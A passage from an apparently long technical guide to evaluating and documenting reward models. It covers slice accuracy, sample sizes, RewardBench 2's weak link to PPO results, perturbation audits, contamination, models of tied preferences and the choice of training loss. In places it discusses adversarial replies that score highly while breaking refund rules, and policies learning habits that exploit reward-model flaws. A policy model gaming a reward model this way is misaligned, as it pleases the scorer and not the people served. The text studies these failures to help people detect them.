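| Replies lengthened or reworded, same meaning | 400 | 76% | ±4.2 |
| Adversarial: courteous replies that break refund rules | 400 | 58% | ±4.8 |

The adversarial slice contains answers that someone wrote or searched for because they might score highly without being good. The scorer does little better than chance on these answers, which should worry the shop more than any other result in the table.

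The 69% is harder to interpret. People also disagree more about close pairs, which are common when one policy writes both replies. If labellers agree with the majority verdict on only 72% of these pairs, the scorer is nearly as good as a person. If they agree on 90%, it has a serious problem. Each slice therefore needs the labellers' own agreement next to the accuracy. (Whether the predicted probabilities are right on each slice is a matter of calibration.)

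Slices can also follow qualities of the answer. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on reward models' internal representations to test whether they could detect six qualities, such as harmlessness and verbosity. On the easier version of the test, UltraRM-13B, an open reward model, averaged 74.4%, slightly above the 73.5% of an ordinary chat model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. But on harmlessness UltraRM scored only 54.5%, compared with the chat model's 78.1%. The averages don't show this large gap, although the test measures what information a representation contains, which is not quite the same as what the score uses.

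The card should report the reward model's score on the worst slice of the evaluation data next to its average score. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes earlier work in which pessimistic evaluations of reward models indicated downstream performance better than averages did.

### Sample sizes and intervals

For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the usual approximate 95% interval is

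$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 80% accuracy on 100 pairs, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 1,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. Ten times as many labels shrink the margin only to about a third of its size, so a team with a limited budget has to choose its slices carefully.

Comparing two slices takes more data than measuring one. If the shop finds 80% on one slice and 74% on another, with 100 pairs in each, the 95% interval for the six-point difference is about ±12 points. With 1,000 pairs in each, it is about ±4 points, so the difference is clear.

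The formula assumes the pairs are independent. If the shop takes ten pairs from each of 100 prompts, and the scorer tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the shop has closer to 100 independent observations than 1,000. The formula is also unreliable for error rates near 0% or 100%. If the scorer makes no mistakes on 300 forbidden-refund pairs, the computed interval has zero width, but a scorer with a true error rate of 1% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

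Finally, testing many slices produces false alarms. If a team tests 20 slices at the 5% level and none has a real drop, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" drop, assuming the tests are independent.

### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench 2 is the best case for replacing a team's own slices with a public benchmark score, because the paper tested how well the benchmark's scores predict results in use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and the answers come from 20 models or from people. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

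| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some made on request | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding a letter | Programs |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong results | Majority vote, then people |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with requests a model should refuse | Rubrics and people |
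| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong where several answers would be right | People |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. Scores on the small domains are also noisy. The best instruction-following result among the leading models, 66.3% on 160 prompts, has an interval of about ±7 points.

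The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87. This is a strong result, but the answers all came from a single, fairly weak generator. The researchers tried stronger generators and dropped them, because so many of the 16 answers were correct that the selection made little difference. A team with a strong policy should therefore expect a weaker correlation.

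Reinforcement learning gave a different picture. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm) and measured the result on nine tasks, on which the untrained policy averaged 54.1. Apart from one that had learned from deliberately reversed preferences, seven of these reward models had the same learning rate and a single pass through the data, which makes them easy to compare:

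| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
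| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet training against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. With the same data and settings, a reward model that started from the policy's own checkpoint improved the policy by 6.3 points. The prompts mattered less. The reward model trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run, ended one or two points behind its counterparts trained on Tulu data.

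Among reward models that matched the policy in both respects, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7. Only the three that had learned from reversed preferences did clearly worse. Across the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. That figure depends on which reward models the team picked, but it is enough to show that a leaderboard can be badly misleading.

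Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both built from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. An entry such as "based on Llama 3.1 8B" would have left out the difference that mattered most. The card needs to name the exact starting checkpoints of the reward model and the policy.

Nobody has shown why the mismatch hurts. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or its relatives. This bias may be part of the explanation, as may the low score variance that Razin and colleagues describe. The evidence is limited to one policy and three mismatched reward models, all with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. The gap persisted when the team lowered the KL penalty. The results are for the best checkpoint over several settings, so we can't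 tell from them what happens when a team trains for too long. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and rebuild it from their own policy's lineage, which seems right on this evidence.

Other researchers have found equally weak links between accuracy and training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation among top models between scores on the original RewardBench and performance after RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of generative reward models on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.366 with the quality of the policies they trained. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and differences that small would mostly be noise on a test set of 1,000 pairs. A score that also checked the reward models' stated reasons correlated at 0.947, but that score is the paper's own proposal and needs independent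 confirmation.

### Reward Auditor's perturbation tests

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed method for testing changes that should not alter a reward model's verdict. It applies ten changes to pairs from an existing benchmark, RM-Bench. Five affect the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five affect the answers: synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with length and formatting.

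For each pair $i$, they compute the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins, before the change ($M_i$) and after it ($M'_i$), and take the difference $d_i = M_i - M'_i$. The effect size and the test statistic are

$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(d)}{\text{sd}(d)}, \qquad \hat t = \hat e\sqrt{N}.$$

Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation between easy and hard pairs, so the test needs far fewer pairs than a comparison of two separate slices. To get a p-value, the method flips the sign of each $d_i$ at random, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this $B$ times. If the change had no systematic effect, the real statistic would look like one of the shuffled values. If $c$ of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect size exceeds a tolerance $m$.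 Because Zang and colleagues run ten tests on each model, they also adjust the thresholds with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

Suppose the invented shop adds typing errors to 400 prompts and the scorer's confidence falls by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The effect size is 0.2 and the test statistic is 4. If none of 9,999 shuffles reaches 4, the p-value is 0.0001. The drop is almost certainly real, but the scorer passes if the shop tolerates effects up to 0.3 and fails if it tolerates only 0.1. Zang and colleagues leave the tolerance to the user, so the shop should record it on the card before running the test. In their own training experiment, they derived the tolerance from the results.

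They audited 26 reward models. They report in the text that 21 had vulnerabilities on chat questions, but their table shows at least one significant drop for 22. Translation caused a significant drop in all 22 and synonyms in 20. Changing the answers generally did more harm than changing the prompts, as in LeVine and colleagues' experiment. The reward models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 ranking with 84.1, had significant drops under six of the ten changes. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 75.8, had none.

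Some of these drops may not be errors. Zang and colleagues describe the altered answers as semantically equivalent, but elsewhere they write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core of the response". If a synonym changes the meaning, a scorer should be less confident. If a customer writes in English and both replies are in French, the better reply may lose most of its advantage. Before using such a slice, a team should have people relabel a sample of the altered pairs and exclude the changes that alter their verdicts.

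The average can also miss damage. If a change raises the reward model's confidence from 0.4 to 0.7 on half of the pairs and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4 on the other half, the mean difference is zero and the model passes, even though every verdict has flipped. A card should report the share of flipped verdicts as well.

Zang and colleagues then trained policies against ten of the reward models, once on clean data and once with the changes applied. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the more often the policy trained with the changes lost to the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This suggests that the audit measures something that matters in training. However, they chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to inflate a correlation, and trained on the same RM-Bench chat data they had audited. The comparison also tests how well training withstands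 the changes, and a policy can still learn bad habits from a reward model that withstands them.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated when its items have influenced the reward model it is supposed to test, most obviously by appearing in the training data. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty common evaluations of language models and found no overlap, so shared prompts do not inflate their correlations. But this check can't rule out contamination in reward models trained after they published the benchmark, so the card should give the date of the training data and the method used to search it for test items.

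Contamination can also happen without any copying. Suppose a team trains 20 checkpoints that each have a true accuracy of 70% on instruction following, and keeps the one that scores best on RewardBench 2's 160 instruction-following prompts. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 77% on average. Real checkpoints share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but readers can allow for it only if the card includes the number of checkpoints the team compared.

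Something like this seems to have happened to the first version of the benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024). Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently bring better results on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions agreed less for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, and suspect that developers had optimised for the first version.

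Researchers have also begun to use its successor, RewardBench 2, in development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 subsets to improve its judging instructions, then tested on the remaining 1,263. The split is acceptable and the paper discloses it, but the result is not comparable with a score from a model developed without the benchmark. Readers could not tell this from a card that gave only the final score.

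### The incomplete list

Any list of slices is incomplete, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward answers that nobody thought to test. For example, the shop's tests for forbidden refunds would not show that the policy could learn to promise free shipping. A critic could reasonably conclude that good slice results will make a team overconfident.

Automatically flagging unfamiliar answers would help, but a simple method that uses only the reward model's scores works poorly. LeVine and colleagues tested one on translated text. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated answers, it identified the translated pair 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When only the prompts were translated, it was right 63% of the time. Most of the changes a policy learns in training are much subtler than a switch from English to French.

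A better remedy is a test slice that can reveal flaws nobody predicted. The team can sample 64 replies per prompt from the policy it is about to train, keep the highest-scoring one, and have people compare it with a randomly chosen reply. If the top-scoring replies are no better than the random ones, or share a strange habit, the reward model probably has a flaw. This tests the reward model only on policies close to the starting one. Best-of-n moves the policy by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats of KL divergence, which is about 3.2 for 64 replies, and reaching the 10 nats of a modest training run would take about 60,000 replies per prompt. To test the reward model at larger distances, the team has to collect new labels during the run.

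Passing every slice doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise against, as the critic says. But the list of slices also shows a later team what nobody tested. If the shop's card has no slice for free shipping, a team planning to let the assistant offer it knows that it needs new labels first.

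## Ties

A tie is a judgement that neither of two answers is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns a score difference into a probability of winning, has no outcome for a tie, so a team has to decide what to do with ties before it trains a reward model. The decision affects how large the learned score gaps are and how closely the scores of equally good answers agree. Both matter in reinforcement learning because, under the standard objective, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the score gap. Suppose the invented shop's reward model scores two equally good replies 0.5 points apart and β is 0.1. If the reference policy gave both replies equally often, the ideal policy would give the higher-scoring one about 148 times as often as the other.

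### What counts as a tie

Teams record at least four different situations as ties:

| Situation | Example from the invented shop | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Two replies give the correct refund date in different words | Equal scores |
| Undetectable difference | One refund date is wrong, but labellers can't see the order | Nothing until someone checks the order |
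| Disagreement | Half the labellers prefer a brisk reply, half a longer one | It depends on whose preferences count |
| Refusal to judge | An AI labeller won't compare two replies to an abusive message | Nothing about the score gap |

Undetectable differences between responses do little harm if they are small. But training a reward model to treat a correct date and an invented one as equal teaches it to ignore whether dates are invented.

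Averaging verdicts can make disagreement look like a tie. NVIDIA's team dropped pairs from *HelpSteer2-Preference* when their average preference rounded to zero. Each pair had three verdicts and there was no tie option, so each dropped pair must have been a two-to-one split between slight preferences.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives three examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, in which the average reward gap between two replies, across ten reward models, is almost exactly zero. In one, a user wants a running routine, and both replies ask what kind. Those replies are probably equally good. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and one reply is a list while the other is a rambling paragraph about poverty. Readers could easily have strong and opposite preferences between those two.

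Refusals need their own count because they cluster on certain topics. If the shop drops them without counting them, its scorer may have no labels on abusive customers. A refusal also provides no evidence that two texts are close, because the judge has not compared them. By contrast, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked a language model to name the features on which two texts differed. Their statistical model treats an unmentioned feature as evidence that the texts are close on it, after allowing for how readily the judge mentions that feature in general.

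### Common treatments

The simplest treatment is to give labellers no tie option. What the reward model learns then depends on how labellers choose when they have no preference. Suppose the shop's labellers would call two equally good replies tied one third of the time and otherwise split evenly between them, and that when forced to choose in the tied cases they take the longer reply 70% of the time. The longer reply then wins 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 57% of comparisons between equals, which gives it a score advantage of 0.27. With β at 0.1, that makes the policy favour longer replies by about 15 to 1. HelpSteer2-Preference deliberately created the opposite habit by including a brevity rule in its guidelines.

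Other teams drop ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3 team, which discarded pairs with similar answers at one stage of training. Qwen2's developers avoided ties by having a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers. Dropping ties is easy, but it wastes labels the team has paid for, and the reward model never trains on pairs that should score equally.

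A team can also pick the winner of each tie at random or count a tie as half a win for each answer. The two methods have the same effect on average, but half-wins add less noise. Some analysts count a tie as a full win for both answers. The last option is to use a model that treats a tie as a third outcome.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Rao and Kupper proposed their model in 1967. They assumed that a judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. With $d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the probabilities are

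$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

An answer has to score α points higher than the other to win half of their comparisons. At α = 0 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Many papers use $e^{\alpha}$ as the parameter and call it ν, θ or k.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement, that ties should leave the ratio of wins to losses unchanged. That ratio is therefore $e^d$, as in Bradley–Terry. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities:

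$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{Z}, \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{e^{-d/2}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{Z},$$

where $Z = e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu$. Equal answers tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$ under Davidson and $(e^{\alpha}-1)/(e^{\alpha}+1)$ under Rao–Kupper. Both come to one third when ν = 0.5 and $e^{\alpha}$ = 2.

Now take one pair of replies with a true score gap of 1. With those parameters, Davidson's model gives the better reply a win probability of 0.507, a tie 0.307 and a loss 0.186. Rao–Kupper gives 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155. If the shop collects a very large number of labels on this pair, it will learn the following gap:

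| Treatment of ties | Ties arise as in Davidson | Ties arise as in Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Half a win each, or a coin flip | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| A full win each | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Fit Davidson's model | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Fit the Rao–Kupper model | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model because 0.507/0.186 is still $e$. Under Rao–Kupper the threshold turns 42% of the weaker reply's Bradley–Terry wins into ties but only 21% of the stronger reply's, so the remaining verdicts exaggerate the gap. Half-wins have the opposite effect and shrink it. Liu and colleagues derive the general formula for coin flips under Rao–Kupper, with $\theta = e^{\alpha}$:

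$$\hat d = d + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

The shrinkage can't exceed $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 at θ = 2 and 0.96 at θ = 5.

An explicit tie model is only as good as its assumption about where ties come from, as the last two rows of the table show. The shop can't tell which assumption is right from one pair, since either model can match any win, tie and loss rates exactly. Using several pairs helps only a little. If reply A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties gives gaps of 1.31 for A over B, 1.31 for B over C and 2.52 for A over C. Consistent scores would make the last gap 2.62, and it would take a lot of labels to detect the difference.

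How much the treatment of ties matters depends on the tie rate. Let $t$ be the probability that equal answers tie. For small gaps, the formulas imply that dropping ties multiplies the gap by 1 under Davidson and by $1+t$ under Rao–Kupper, while counting ties as half-wins multiplies it by $1-t$ and $1-t^2$ respectively. The choice between the two treatments hardly matters if $t$ is 5%, but it matters a good deal if $t$ is a third.

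Even then, a change in β can undo the effect if all the gaps are stretched by the same factor. A tie rate that varies by topic is a worse problem. If the shop's labellers often record ties on tone but almost never on refund rules, dropping ties under Rao–Kupper exaggerates differences in tone relative to differences over refunds. A card should give the tie rate for each type of prompt, with refusals and split panels counted separately, and the exact rule the team applied to ties.

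### Training experiments

Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO uses the difference between the policy's log-probability for a response and the reference policy's as an implicit score. For two translation tasks, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For a summarisation task, the researchers chose ties using the gaps between scores from a model they had already trained.

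Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better answer as the winner, worsened results on all three tasks. The researchers then replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao–Kupper or Davidson, setting the parameters so that equally good answers tie half the time. Trained on the same mixture, these versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy. In these experiments, a developer who cared only about the best achievable quality would therefore have lost little by dropping ties.

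On held-out tied translations, however, with β at 0.1, the gaps between implicit scores had a standard deviation of 13.2 after ordinary DPO on clear pairs, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version and 2.0 for Davidson's. Under Bradley–Terry a gap of 13 means near certainty, so the model trained without ties was often almost certain about pairs that were ties by construction. Part of the improvement came from including tied pairs in the training data, since ordinary DPO on clear and tied pairs together reduced the standard deviation to 4.8. With the Rao–Kupper formula as the classifier, the tie-aware model recognised 72% of tied pairs instead of 33%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

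Liu and colleagues argue more strongly for modelling ties, but their evidence is weaker. They first ran a simulation in which the labels came from the Rao–Kupper model itself. A reward model trained with the tie formula recovered the true gaps better than one trained without it, but its average error was only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

The paper's main experiment needed real preferences with ties. Human labels for ties were scarce and expensive, which the paper gives as its main limitation, so two language models judged whether the answers in HH-RLHF were equally good. Llama3-70B found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen2-72B found 3,553. This fourfold difference between judges given the same prompt is a reason to record the labeller with any tie rate.

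They then trained a small model with DPO, with and without the tie formula, on mixtures with increasing shares of ties. The tie-aware version won more often as the share rose, and it won clearly when the data was all ties. They conclude that tied samples improve the reward model. However, DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit gap starts at zero, which is where the tie loss is lowest. The tie-aware model should therefore hardly have changed when trained only on ties, and the comparison was probably between a nearly untrained model and one trained on arbitrary verdicts. That is decent evidence that forcing verdicts on tied pairs does harm, but it doesn't show that a model learns anything useful from ties.

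Their choice of θ = 5 is also questionable. At that value, equal answers should tie two thirds of the time, and answers with a reward gap of 3 should tie 19% of the time. Most gaps in HH-RLHF are smaller than 3, according to an estimate they cite, yet their judges called only 0.5% and 2.2% of pairs tied. The team had picked 5 because it gave the best test accuracy in an earlier experiment on data without ties.

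The label "tie" can be calculated from ratings. For *Reward Lightning*, a paper on video generation, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five annotators rate videos from 1 to 3 on text alignment, motion and visual quality. They added the ratings with weights of 2, 2 and 1 and called a pair tied if the totals differed by at most 1. If the ratings are whole numbers, a video that is one point better in visual quality alone ties with the other video, even though the annotators noticed the difference. So does a video that is one point better on text alignment but one point worse on motion.

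The appendix to Cheng and colleagues' paper describes a Rao–Kupper loss for ties with k = 5, but the training objective in the main text has no tie term, so readers can't be sure how ties entered training. On one benchmark, the reward model chose correctly on 72.2% of pairs with ties included and 86.6% without them. A card that reports a single accuracy figure has to specify whether it includes ties. The model beat VideoAlign, the strongest competitor that scores decoded video, by 11 to 13 points on these measures. The tie loss is unlikely to explain the lead, because Cheng and colleagues took it from the VideoAlign paper, though none of the ablations in the main text isolates its effect.

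### A poor fit for Davidson's model

The clearest result against an explicit tie model comes from ranking ordinary machine-learning algorithms. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, treated each dataset as a match between classifiers and declared a tie when the difference in accuracy was small compared with its variation across test subsets. The largest comparison covered 16 classifiers and 132 datasets:

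| Treatment of ties | WAIC (lower is better) | Observed counts inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A full win each | 760 | 95% |
| Half a win each | 774 | 92% |
| Drop them | 824 | 85% |
| Davidson's model | 4,730 | 38% |

WAIC measures how well a model should predict new data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Davidson's model predicts the number of ties as well as the wins, while the other treatments predict only the adjusted wins. But even for the wins alone, its intervals were too narrow and contained only 47% of them. Wainer found this surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that some datasets are so easy that almost everything ties. On one of them, four of the five classifiers in a small example reached an accuracy of 1.000. A single tie parameter can't account for tie rates that differ this much between datasets, and the shop would have the same problem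 if its labellers tied on most greetings but few refund disputes.

Two details of the study also matter for a card. Wainer rounded half-wins up, so a single tie between two algorithms counted as a full win for both, and the name "half a win" would have misled anyone repeating the analysis. Papers also write Davidson's parameter differently. Equal items tie one third of the time when it is 0 in Wainer's version and when it is 0.5 in Chen and colleagues' version, so it is safer for a card to state the probability that equal answers tie than the parameter alone.

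### RewardBench 2's Ties subset

A team can test a reward model on ties regardless of how it was trained. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts for the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 with some help from AI models. Each prompt has several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. The score combines two tests: whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread between the highest and lowest correct ones.

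Suppose a scorer gives the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, and the wrong answer "brown" 1.9. It passes the first test because every correct answer scores higher than the wrong one. It fails the second because the margin between the lowest correct answer and the wrong one is only 0.3, while the correct answers are spread over 0.8. If "brown" scored 0.9, the margin would be 1.3 and the scorer would pass both tests. Malik and colleagues want the incentive to be correct to outweigh any incentive to keep giving the same correct answer.

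Reward models that are good at finding a single right answer can do badly on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 96.6 on the Focus domain but only 67.4 on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average but scored 81.2 on Ties, below the 90.6 scored by LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a generative judge. Ties has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

The subset covers ties between equally good answers, where the right answers are easy to list. It doesn't test what a scorer does when labellers disagree or miss a difference between answers. It is also weak evidence about a customer-service assistant, whose acceptable replies vary in wording and length. The shop could write its own version by collecting five acceptable and five unacceptable replies to each of 100 common complaints, then applying the same two tests.

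## Training loss and the meaning of the scores

The rule for ties is part of the training loss, the formula that turns a reward model's errors into a single number that training reduces. Two losses can produce reward models that rank answers almost identically but whose scores mean different things. This matters because the standard reinforcement-learning objective depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

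### The main losses

Take a pair in which a labeller preferred answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$, and let $\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ be the score gap. Here are three losses for such a pair:

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The plain loss comes straight from the Bradley–Terry model. The other two also use $m$, a number for the strength of the preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues set it to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Meta introduced the margin loss with its Llama 2 models. The scaled loss is Wang and colleagues' own proposal, and it has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times in the training data. They calculated all three losses for several cases, including these:

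| Score gap | Strength $m$ | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong) | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 (wrong) | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss can be as high for a pair ranked correctly with too small a gap as for a close pair ranked wrongly. One concern is that such high losses could push the model away from predictions it already gets right. But the loss on a correctly ranked pair still falls as its gap widens in the right direction, so any harm would have to come through other pairs.

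The loss also changes what a gap between two scores means. Suppose 80% of the invented shop's labellers find reply A slightly better than reply B, and the other 20% find B slightly better. With enough labels, the plain and scaled losses both produce a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns back into 80%. The margin loss produces a gap of 2.15, which the formula turns into 90%. Anyone who reads the margin loss's scores as plain Bradley–Terry scores will overestimate how often labellers agree.

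Suppose 60% of labellers find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The plain loss puts A ahead by 0.41, but the scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.69, because 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1. Either result could be what the shop wants, so the card has to record which loss was used.

Regression trains the reward model on ratings of single answers, minimising the squared difference between the score and the rating. Wang and colleagues used helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, so a score near 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt. However, ratings are coarse, and when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

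### The comparison on matched data

Earlier public datasets had either ratings or purpose-made preferences, so nobody could compare the two approaches fairly. Wang and colleagues had both for the same prompts and answers. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on the first RewardBench:

| Loss | Starting point | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | Llama | 92.4 |
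| Regression on helpfulness only | Llama | 93.0 |
| Plain | Llama | 91.5 |
| Margin | Llama | 91.5 |
| Scaled | Llama | 92.7 |
| Plain | Helpfulness regression model | 92.7 |
| Margin | Helpfulness regression model | 93.0 |
| Scaled | Helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |

The paper concludes that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of the preferences. The best result came from training with regression first and then with the scaled loss. The reverse order scored only 92.2.

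The gain from combining the two losses seems to come more from the extra labels than from the second loss. When the second stage used preferences derived from the ratings instead of the separately collected ones, the score was 92.9, about the same as with regression alone.

The differences in the table are also small. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so an accuracy of 93% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points even if the overall score were a plain average over tasks rather than an average of four category scores. The regression models also made two passes through their data, while the others made one. The comparison is good evidence against a large difference between regression and Bradley–Terry, but weaker evidence that the scaled loss is better than the margin loss. A benchmark score is a poor guide to what a policy will learn from a reward model.

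### Training length, checkpoints and code

The plain loss has no minimum at any finite set of scores when the labels are perfectly separable, meaning that the model can rank every training pair correctly. Separable labels are common when each pair has a single label and the model is large. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, doubling every gap reduces the loss, for example from 0.018 at a gap of 4 to 0.0003 at a gap of 8. The size of the scores therefore depends on when training stops. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the gap directly, the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so ten times as much training adds about 2.3 points.

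Two common additions to the loss prevent this growth. Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε:

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

With label smoothing at ε = 0.05, the score gap that minimises the loss for a pair whose labels all agree is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, however long training lasts. But smoothing also shrinks gaps that were already right. If 80% of labellers prefer A, the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.21.

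The other addition is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme values. Adding 0.005 times the sum of the two squared scores to the plain loss stops the gap between the scores from growing past about 3.9. It also favours scores of about 1.95 and −1.95 over scores with the same gap but further from zero, such as 13.9 and 10. A reader told only that a team used "Bradley–Terry" would not know any of this.

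Longer training can also cause overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that training their Bradley–Terry models for more than one epoch (a full pass through the data) led to much higher loss on held-out pairs and lower RewardBench scores. One epoch was only about 53 steps, with 6,766 pairs in batches of 128.

They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, tested the last one and the three with the lowest validation loss on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. They also tried three learning rates, so each figure in the table could be the best of up to 12 results on the benchmark. For the regression model with five qualities, they searched over the weights for combining the qualities into one score. They had 21 possible weights for each quality, or about four million combinations, but the result was below that of the helpfulness-only model. They later learned that 42 of their prompts overlapped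 with RewardBench under a deliberately broad definition of overlap. Without those prompts, the score of 93.7 fell to 93.3.

Their final model scored 94.1 after a further step called ExPO, which extends the change in weights between two models. The final weights were 1.52 times as far from the regression model as the trained weights. A factor of 1.6 scored higher than 1.5 in a coarse search, but 1.52 scored higher than 1.6 in a finer one. Such an uneven curve suggests that some of the last 0.4 points is noise. A card should therefore give the selection rule, the number of candidates and the data used to choose between them.

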